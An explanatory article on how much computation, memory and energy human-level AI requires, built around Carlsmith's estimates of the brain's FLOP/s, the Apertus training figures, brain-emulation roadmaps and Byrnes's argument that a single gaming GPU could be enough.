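# How much computing power, hardware and energy human-level and superhuman AI needs, and whether AI should be defined without reference to its hardware

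## What is being estimated

People have tried for decades to work out how powerful a computer must be to match the human mind. In well-known early attempts, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each estimated the brain's computing capacity, then extrapolated the growth of computer hardware to predict the year when machines would reach it. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of estimating that capacity in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

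The subject contains three questions. How much computation, memory and energy does an AI system need to perform as well as people do, or better? Can engineers build it only in silicon chips, or also in living nerve cells and other devices? Should a definition of AI mention the amount of these resources or the material? The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early answer to the third question in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which defined a superintelligence purely by what it can do and left open whether it runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Some laws, by contrast, attach duties to a model once the computation used to train it passes a set amount.

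### Amounts and rates of computation

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. For example, a shop till adding up a bill for three kinds of goods multiplies each price by a quantity and adds the result to a running total. This takes three multiplications and three additions, or 6 FLOP. A till that processes a thousand such bills every second performs 6,000 FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and about 5.2 × 10^8 FLOP in a day.

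The neural networks behind current AI mostly do this kind of arithmetic, with stored numbers called weights or parameters in place of the prices. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts each multiply-and-add as two FLOP on its methods page, *Estimation*.

FLOP is an amount of computation and FLOP/s is a rate. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares them to a stock and a flow. The abbreviation "FLOPs" can mean either, which leads to errors. Commenters under *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed one example. Someone had compared the brain's roughly 10^16 "flops" with the roughly 10^23 "flops" used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and wondered why human-level AI had not arrived when the second number was ten million times larger. The brain figure is a rate and the GPT-3 figure is an amount, so dividing the second by the first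 gives a time, 10^7 seconds. As one reply noted, if both numbers hold, training GPT-3 took as much computation as a brain performs in around 100 days.

### Four separate requirements

"How much computing power does it need?" can mean at least four things, and the differences can be shown with one example, Apertus, an open language model from a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its makers have published unusually full records, though it is not among the most capable models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

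One quantity to estimate is the number of operations per second needed to run the system. A model of this type performs roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so the larger Apertus needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s at ten tokens a second. This rule of thumb omits some computation that grows with the length of the text.

*Memory and the speed of reading it.* At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, the weights fill 140 gigabytes. NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin NVL72*, the product page for a current AI system, lists for each Rubin chip a peak of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at that precision, 288 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. If arithmetic were the only limit, one chip could generate more than 28,000 Apertus tokens per second. But to generate a single stream of text, it has to read all 140 gigabytes again for every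 token, and the bandwidth allows that only about 137 times per second, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators recover much of the loss by serving many users with each reading of the weights. Even so, Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, conclude that memory is the decisive constraint on such models.

Brain simulation runs into the same limit. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connection strengths of a simulated brain, and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. For his own figures, Carlsmith assumes, as an idealisation, that memory and communication are adequate. A computer whose data sheet matches one of his FLOP/s figures may therefore still be inadequate.

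*Total computation to train it.* For each token, the model does a forward pass, which takes two FLOP per parameter, and then a backward pass to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is about six FLOP per parameter per token. For the larger Apertus this gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 6.74 × 10^24 that Hernández-Cano and colleagues report. Training requires a certain amount of computation but no particular speed, so a developer can do it slowly on a few machines or quickly on many. A single Rubin chip would need more than fifty years at its peak rate, and well over a century at the 30–50% of peak that Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs. The developers used up to 4,096 chips of an older type at once.

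Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Hardware that can easily run a human-level system may therefore be far too small to train one.

*Energy* use is also measured both as a rate (power, in watts) and as an amount (in watt-hours). *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the model's successor, puts the pretraining of the first release at roughly 5 gigawatt-hours. The operation count alone does not determine energy use, because moving data also takes a lot of energy. According to Patel and Singh, fetching one 64-bit number from memory outside the chip takes at least hundreds of times as much energy as an arithmetic operation on the chip. Better memory design can therefore reduce electricity use without changing the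 number of FLOP.

Developers can, to some extent, trade computation in training for computation at run time. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, uses more computation when it runs and may need less in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in a model that does extra work at run time. A training figure therefore means little without some account of how much computation the system uses when it runs.

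### The brain

Nearly all the estimates start from the human brain, the only system known to perform the whole range of human cognitive tasks. It has about 86 billion neurons, cells that send and receive signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There the spike can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that effect as a single number, the synaptic weight, and much of learning consists of changes in these weights. Carlsmith's summary of the study, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), puts the number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15 and gives a preferred average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second. The brain runs on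 roughly 20 watts, and demanding, goal-directed tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest, according to a review reported in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

These counts are less certain than their frequent use suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the figure of 86 billion neurons to a study of four male brains, which supports an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got a range of 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges barely overlap, and there is no agreed explanation for the difference. The disagreement matters little here because it is well under a factor of two, whereas estimates of the brain's computation differ by several orders of magnitude. The larger uncertainty is how much arithmetic it takes to do the work of a neuron or synapse.

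### Enough, and strictly required

If a certain rate of computation would let a machine do everything a brain does, that rate is sufficient but may not be necessary, since a better design might need only a thousandth of it. Carlsmith compares this to a builder who wants to know whether the available bricks will span a river and can study only an old bridge at the same spot. Counting its bricks may show that 100,000 are enough, but it can't show the minimum, because the builder has examined one bridge and hasn't worked out the limits of bridge-building.

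One working example, or one convincing model of how the brain does the job, shows that an amount of computing power is enough. Showing that an amount is required means ruling out every design that uses less, including those nobody has thought of, so the evidence is lopsided. Carlsmith stresses that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough, and words the main conclusions accordingly: 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not *enough*, and it is unlikely that more than 10^21 is *required*.

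Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, those tasks are an exception, and the brain's resources also give some indication of the minimum needed for them. Carlsmith reports this suggestion but does not test it.

Talk of the computing power "equivalent" to the brain adds to the confusion, because the amount depends on what the computer is for, just as the number of bricks equivalent to the old steel bridge depends on what the bricks are for. The estimate will differ depending on whether the machine only needs to do the same tasks, must do them in a brain-like way, or must have a design that engineers could realistically find by training.

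Experts also disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Some of those Carlsmith spoke to start from simple models of neurons that have had some success, and ask for evidence that more detail is needed. Others start from the full biophysical complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can safely be left out. Because so little is known about what most brain circuits do, the starting point largely determines the answer.

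### The right software

Anyone who estimates the hardware needed also assumes a program that uses it well. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly four hundred times the rate that Carlsmith judged probably enough, but it did not think like a person because nobody had the software. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith noted that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers had enough computing power to simulate such a small nervous system, but they didn't know enough about what its cells do.

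Researchers also cannot infer the software directly from the hardware. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied their field's standard methods to a simulated microprocessor simple enough for them to observe and manipulate every part. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

Machine learning changes the problem because training uses computation and data to produce software that no one knows how to write by hand. The computation needed for training is therefore a rough measure of what it takes to get the missing program, and forecasters now care about it at least as much as about the speed of the finished system. The measure is rough because it assumes a training method that works and enough suitable data.

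### Human-level at what?

Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs. One example is to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it within an hour. Another is to take a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, review it about as well as an average reviewer would. A third is to get a perfect score in six hours on a fresh set of problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Whether the machine is conscious is irrelevant. The time limits matter because they make a task require a rate of computation. Without a deadline, a task fixes at most an amount of computation, which a slow machine could eventually complete.

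As of late 2026, AI systems surpass human experts in parts of mathematics and programming but fall short of ordinary competence in other work. The computing power needed for human-level AI therefore depends on the task. For tasks that existing systems already do, the computing power they use is known to be enough, while the amount needed for other tasks has to be estimated. A figure can't be checked unless the tasks it covers are specified.

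An estimate must also specify which people the machine is compared with. Carlsmith has in mind the brain of one generic person, not a machine that equals both the best physicist and the best tennis player. Bostrom sets a much higher standard for superintelligence, which must be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. A program that only beats every mathematician at proving theorems does not qualify. Neither does the scientific community as a whole, which can do many things no individual can but, as Bostrom points out, cannot hold a conversation.

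## Estimating the brain's operations per second

Most figures for the brain's computing power come from one of three methods. Some researchers count the signals that pass between neurons and assign a number of operations to each. Others take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up the computing power that job requires to the whole brain. Others estimate the computing power needed to simulate the brain's own workings, in more or less detail. The results range from about 10^12 to more than 10^25 FLOP/s, and a few choices explain most of the difference.

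### Counting signals

Bostrom multiplied four numbers: 10^11 neurons, 5 × 10^3 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits of information per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he reported as 10^17 operations per second. Bostrom treated this as close to an upper limit. The true value might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together before their signal stands out from the noise.

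Carlsmith makes the same kind of count with different numbers:

| | Bostrom | Carlsmith, low | Carlsmith, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 5 × 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Signals per second in the whole brain | 5 × 10^16 | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| Multiplied by | 5 bits | 1 FLOP | 100 FLOP |
| Result | 2.5 × 10^17 | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The two authors differ most over the firing rate. A single neuron can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all its neurons to fire that fast. Peter Lennie (2003) calculated the energy each spike uses and estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. At 1.8 spikes per second, the neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 they would use more than the whole body. Recordings from living brains often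 show higher rates than Lennie's estimate, but electrodes tend to pick up active cells and miss quiet ones. Carlsmith considers an average of 100 too high but 10 possible, which would raise the top of his range tenfold.

For the last factor, Bostrom uses the amount of information a signal carries, 5 bits, while Carlsmith estimates the number of arithmetic operations needed to process it. In the simplest model, a spike that arrives at a synapse shifts the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, which a computer can reproduce with one addition, or 1 FLOP. In a real synapse, the effect builds up and fades as channels in the membrane open and close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 to leave room for other complications. The range from 1 to 100 FLOP accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's overall range, and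 the synapse count and firing rate account for one each.

A model must also calculate when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a typical model recalculates the state of every neuron at least a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives, which roughly cancels the difference. The simple threshold function used in artificial neural networks needs the least computation. Calculated every 10 milliseconds, it takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain. A model by Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns, takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

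The estimate must also include learning. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains artificial networks, adds computation of the same order as running the network. Some of the brain's changes are also much slower than spikes. In adult mice, for instance, only 3–5% of dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths that carry many of the synapses, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith therefore allows no more computation for learning than for synaptic signals, though he counts learning among the largest uncertainties. Adding the three estimates together would triple the range, but he ignores this because his other roundings are much coarser.

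Counting synaptic operations differently could shift the whole range. Carlsmith counts them only when a spike arrives at the synapse. A program that instead updates every synapse every millisecond performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, before any allowance for complexity.

Carlsmith lists nine published estimates, including Bostrom's, that multiply synapses by firing rates in this way. They range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, although they don't all count the same kind of operation. Even where they agree, the agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because all nine would be wrong if spikes through synapses were the wrong thing to count.

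### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

Moravec based his estimate on a whole piece of nervous tissue, so he did not need to know what a single synapse does. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of cells at the back of the eye that carries out the first stage of vision and sends the result to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement in a small patch of an image took around 100 calculations. With one patch per fibre and ten images a second, this gives 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations per second for the retina. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, which Moravec rounded to 100,000 to get 10^14 calculations per second for the brain.

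This estimate is roughly a thousandth of Bostrom's own and allows each neuron only 1,000 operations a second. To run on so few operations, a program would have to replace whole groups of neurons with something simpler that does the same job. Bostrom saw no reason to think the retina more redundant than the cortex. If anything, he expected it to be less redundant, because evolution has probably optimised such a basic task more thoroughly than higher thought.

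However, besides finding edges and movement, the retina anticipates the path of a moving object, adapts to changing light, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. The scaling factor is also uncertain. By weight, it is 4,000 to 100,000, depending on which measurement of the retina is used. By number of neurons it is 1,000 to 10,000, and by number of synapses 100,000 to a million. Multiplying Moravec's 10^9 by these factors gives anything from 10^12 to 10^15.

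Newer models of the retina give much higher figures. These models are neural networks trained to predict how ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, spike in response to natural images. Carlsmith calculated that a three-layer network for salamander cells (Maheswaranathan et al., 2019) needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, and a two-layer network for primate cells (Batty et al., 2017) needs about 10^8. A million cells would then need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the same scaling factors give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

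Carlsmith considers this only weak evidence for a higher requirement. The computation per cell depends heavily on how many cells share one network. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell if it serves about ten cells, as in a typical experiment, and falls to 10^7 only if it serves 2,500. No one has shown that the networks need to be as large as they are. Predicting every spike may also be harder than doing the visual work the spikes support. Ordinary image-recognition networks process larger, colour images and do much that the retina doesn't, but use only about 10^10 FLOP/s. The salamander network needs twice that for a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels.

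A figure scaled up from the retina could also be too low. Signals in the retina flow almost entirely one way, its cells have fewer connections than those of the cortex, and it probably changes less with experience. If learning and feedback require a lot of computation, the figure will underestimate the brain's operations per second.

One can also estimate the brain's computing power by comparing image-recognition networks with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, has the right answer among its first five guesses 95% of the time, which is roughly human accuracy. It uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. Nobody knows what share of the brain does the same job, so estimates for the whole brain depend on the share assumed. A share of a thousandth gives 10^13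 FLOP/s, and a millionth gives 10^16.

The comparison is reasonable because networks trained on photographs develop detectors for lines and curves much like those in the brain, and they are among the best predictors of how neurons in the visual cortex respond. But the visual cortex is clearly doing other things too. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded 307 neurons in the first processing area of the visual cortex in monkeys. The image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them. In mice, neurons in this area also respond to the animal's own movements. People also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object and usually cope better with altered pictures than the networks do. For these reasons, Carlsmith concludes from the visual cortex only that the range of 10^13 to 10^17 is probably not much too low.

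Eric Drexler, a researcher on future technologies, made several comparisons of this type, using networks for image recognition, speech and translation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of published estimates, reports his conclusion that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. His comparisons also depend on matching each network to the right share of the brain.

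### Emulating the brain in detail

Counting signals and scaling up from a part are both ways to estimate how much computation is needed to do what the brain does. An emulation has to meet a stricter standard. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that a simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions but will probably make up a memory if asked about one from childhood that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory, or report that there was none.

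In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a "roadmap" to whole brain emulation, with estimates of the computing power it would take. AI Impacts lists their figures for the three levels of detail that participants in a workshop considered most plausible:

| Level of detail | What the program tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest year for a supercomputer, as predicted in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | The firing of each neuron and the strength of each synapse | 10^18 | 2019 |
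| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of the cell | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | The above, plus the concentrations of chemicals in the cell | 10^25 | 2044 |

The people at the workshop were not a random sample of neuroscientists, and they picked only some of the levels on the roadmap's list. The full list runs from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that averages over groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules.

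The roadmap's estimate for the spiking network is higher than one based on counting signals, mostly because the roadmap updates every synapse at every time step instead of only when a spike arrives. Its usual method would be to take 10^15 synapses, allow 10 FLOP for each, and update them all 1,000 times a second. That makes 10^19 FLOP/s, so the published 10^18 looks inconsistent, as Carlsmith notes. Counting signals gives only 10^15 FLOP/s for the same synapses, at one spike a second and 1 FLOP per spike.

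A program that copies a machine part by part repeats everything the parts do, including whatever has no effect on the result. To show how much this can matter, Carlsmith treats a computer chip as if nobody knew how it worked. NVIDIA's V100 has 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. At 1 FLOP per transistor per tick, the estimate comes to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. When Michael Steil and collaborators simulated the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, transistor by transistor, their copy ran at about a thousandth of the original speed, on a computer whose clock was about a thousand times faster.

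It doesn't follow that estimates for the brain are too high by a similar factor, because nobody knows which parts of the brain correspond to transistors and which to finished calculations. A model at the wrong level can also leave out something essential, and then it won't do the task however fast it runs.

Zanichelli and colleagues say that how much detail a brain emulation needs is an open question that only experiments can settle. They report that large clusters of graphics processors, the chips behind current AI, have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons. So far this shows that the hardware can handle simulations of that size. An engineer who only wants a machine that does the brain's work needs to copy the brain only if every simpler design fails, so the emulation figures are best read as estimates of the computing power needed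 in that case.

### Can one neuron do the work of a network?

Neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, the branching extensions of the cell body. Dendrites combine these inputs in complicated ways and can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies. Simple models leave this out and treat a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the sum is large enough.

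Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the complexity of a single neuron. They looked for an artificial neural network that could predict, to the millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed the effects of these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

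Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiply-and-adds for each millisecond of the cell's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of the range from signal counting. If every neuron contributes that much to thought, the lower estimates are much too small.

But Beniaguev and colleagues describe the network's size as an upper bound, because a more thorough search might find a smaller network. The network also had to predict exact voltages and spike times, while the brain may often use only firing rates. Besides, a system can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast but can't do the computing that a supercomputer does.

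Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing the high figure directly by teaching a living pyramidal neuron a task that seems to require a network of this size, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the figure. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, suggested a reason to expect dendrites to add little computation: their tree-like branching limits the ways they can combine their inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and a final non-linear step, such as applying a threshold, takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, and the cell body combines the ten results, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with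 as many non-linear steps as inputs, the total rises about elevenfold.

This calculation compares operations per time step, but the low estimates count operations per spike. Carlsmith warns that if a model has to recalculate every branch every millisecond, a hundred or a thousand branches per neuron could raise the total by the same factor.

A short question can take an enormous amount of computation to answer. The number RSA-240 is only about 800 bits long, but finding its prime factors took the equivalent of around 900 years on a single processor core. This weakens the argument, made by some experts, that a neuron must be simple because so little information goes in and out of it.

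Carlsmith concludes that dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute it takes to model when neurons fire. He still doesn't let one new result outweigh the success of simpler models. That seems right, because the experiment measured the compute needed for one way of predicting a neuron's behaviour, and nobody has shown that thinking depends on every detail of that prediction.

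### Other cells and slower signals

Besides spikes, the brain uses neuromodulators, chemicals that regulate the activity of whole groups of cells. They clearly affect how people and animals behave, but a model can represent many of them with few operations because they spread slowly, by diffusion, and act on many cells at once. Some are also released rarely; it may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet of a neuropeptide, one of the larger signalling molecules.

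The brain also contains glia, non-neuronal cells that scientists long regarded as mere support. But in zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes detect when the animal's actions are having no effect and trigger a change in its behaviour. The ratio of glia to neurons is closer to one to one than to the ten to one scientists once assumed. If each glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, including glia would no more than double the total. One estimate puts the energy consumption of a non-neuronal cell at about 3% of a neuron's, which suggests that it processes less information. However, a single human astrocyte may influence some two million synapses, and astrocytes can respond to nearby activity in little more than a tenth of a second.

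Electrical synapses, through which current flows directly from one neuron to another, might need more computation than their small number suggests, because a model may have to update them at every time step and not just when a spike arrives. With a thousand time steps a second and about one spike a second at each chemical synapse, electrical synapses would need more computation in total than chemical ones unless they were at least a thousand times rarer.

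Carlsmith's best guess is that none of these mechanisms adds much to the total. He relies heavily on the view of most computational neuroscientists, who treat them as secondary. This is the weakest part of the case for the lower range, because neuroscientists tend to build their theories around what their instruments can measure. Carlsmith admits that their view may partly reflect the limits of those instruments.

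### Detail that may be noise

Several findings suggest that even a count of individual spikes overestimates the computation needed. Researchers recording from a local network of thousands of neurons find that about ten variables describe most of its activity. The neuroscientist Markus Meister suggested to Carlsmith that the brain uses large numbers of neurons to represent one quantity because a single neuron is too unreliable. A digital computer is reliable enough to store the quantity once.

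A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produces the rhythms that move the stomach muscles. In simulations of part of this circuit, very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced almost the same rhythm. A program doing the circuit's job would therefore not need to copy the values found in any one animal.

But variation isn't always noise. If a neuron responds differently to the same picture on two occasions, the cause may be another input that the experimenter didn't control. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons, considered it an open question whether the brain exploits the randomness of its synapses in complex ways. Eve Marder, an expert on the crustacean circuit, said that its biophysical details help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't do. Some neurons are also extremely precise. Cells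 in the owl's hearing system respond to time differences of less than ten microseconds, which are far too short for a model that advances in milliseconds to capture.

Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower estimate more persuasive on the whole than those for a higher one. With more time, he would have looked first at models that average over groups of neurons, since they might greatly reduce the estimate.

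### The overall judgement and newer estimates

From this evidence, Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%, partly because physics limits how much the brain can compute with the energy it uses. These probabilities are his personal judgments. He is a philosopher by training, and he suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures. He also stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

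Work from 2025 and 2026 has not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) takes a range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s from earlier literature and uses 10^16 as its central value. According to Sharma, the low end counts only the spikes that cross synapses, and including the processing in dendrites and the slower effects of neuromodulators and glia raises the estimate. Sharma uses the central value as a rough unit for expressing the world's computing capacity in brains, and does not claim that a machine with 10^16 FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

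Modeling neurons in more detail gives higher totals. At one million to twenty million FLOP/s for each of 86 billion neurons, the total is 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The lower figure is close to the compute needed to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron, and Carlsmith considered that model more detailed than the brain's tasks require.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) gives an even higher figure of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Ma and Guo simulated small clusters of neurons, arranged in spheres to minimise energy use, and used them to develop a theory of how the whole brain stores and processes information. Their main examples contain five or ten neurons, so extending the results to the brain's 86 billion depends almost entirely on the theory. To support their figure, they calculate that it would make the brain up to 79% efficient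 relative to the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing information. But Laughlin and colleagues (1998), whom Carlsmith cites, estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. The new figure deserves little weight until someone resolves this conflict.

### How Bostrom's hardware dates turned out

Bostrom used the estimates of 10^14 and 10^17 to predict when computers would be fast enough. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 or 18 months, the best machines would reach Moravec's 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and Bostrom's upper figure in about 2015 or 2024. The dates of 2015 and 2024 fit the unrounded product of 2.5 × 10^17, since machines would reach 10^17 in about 2014 or 2022.

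The prediction for the upper figure came true in 2020, when Fugaku reached 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s after 18 doublings in about 22 years, or one every 15 months. By then a single V100 chip, priced at around $10,000, could deliver Moravec's 10^14. A single NVIDIA Rubin chip now exceeds the rate that Carlsmith thought was probably enough. Its peak is 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with two-byte numbers and, by Sharma's figures, about 5 × 10^16 with half-byte numbers, which are much less precise. The 2008 roadmap expected 10^18 as early as 2019, which was slightly too optimistic.

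Bostrom's predictions about software were less accurate. He expected it to come largely from neuroscience, which he believed was close to discovering the brain's learning rules. He wrote that backpropagation, which adjusts a network's weights by working backwards from its errors, was fine for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Developers now use it to train networks with tens of billions of parameters.

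## Memory and the movement of data

As the Apertus example showed, slow memory can leave a fast chip idle most of the time. A program whose data does not fit in one chip's memory must spread the data over many chips, and the links between chips are usually slower than the memory.

Memory bandwidth limits a program's speed when the program performs too few operations on each byte it reads. The RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card for gaming computers in early 2023, can perform about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and read about 10^12 bytes per second. A program must therefore perform about 83 operations per byte to use the card's full computing speed. On a Rubin chip, it must perform about 208. Multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) easily meets this condition, because the processor uses each number many times after fetching it. Simulating a synapse does not, because the program fetches the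 synapse's weight, adds it to a neuron's voltage, and may not need it again for several seconds. With one-byte weights, the RTX 4090's arithmetic units would be idle about 99% of the time.

The imbalance has grown for decades. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has risen threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, processing speed grows 59,000-fold over twenty years, memory bandwidth 110-fold and link bandwidth 29-fold. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan, an American supercomputer of the 2020s, has about 42,400 times the processing speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory. Bostrom based his dates for brain-like hardware on processing speed, which grew fastest.

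### Byrnes's argument for a single gaming computer

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes argued that memory would probably not stop a gaming computer from running a human-level system. By human-level, he meant able to invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could, and he allowed about three years of work on efficiency after people know how to build such a system. On those terms, he gave a 75% chance that a computer with one RTX 4090 would be enough for human speed, and an 85% chance that a high-end gaming computer of 2033 would reach at least a fifth of human speed.

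He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals, allows one operation per signal, and gets a very conservative upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s, which is about what the card can do. At the time, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, for a system that had to meet a lower standard.

Byrnes estimated that the human cortex stores about 10 gigabytes, or roughly 100 billion bits. He started from GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each. He guessed that compression could reduce this to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that the compressed model would still contain 100 times as much as any person knows about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and similar subjects. A person's knowledge of this kind would therefore take up about one gigabyte. He supposed that it occupies about 10% of the cortex, which gives about 10 gigabytes for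 the whole. As a check, someone who stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same amount.

The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, so this is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Duplication may be part of the explanation. An image-recognition program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere in a picture, while each of the many small patches of the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges. Synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. Byrnes admits that he has no explanation as clear as this for most of the cortex outside vision.

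The card could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, which he thinks is very likely enough for thought at human speed. People also don't seem to search everything they know at every moment. Someone may look at a painting and see no connection with a drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing.

One commenter objected that the estimate assumes its conclusion, because it takes for granted that a language model of 2022 already stores everything that human-level language requires. Byrnes dropped his figure of 10 gigabytes in June 2024, after another reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which might take 3 gigabytes even as compressed text. Byrnes now prefers a limit of about 100 gigabytes and says that the change makes little difference to his odds. However, the card has 24 gigabytes of memory,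 so a system that used the full 100 would need five such cards, or slower memory elsewhere in the computer.

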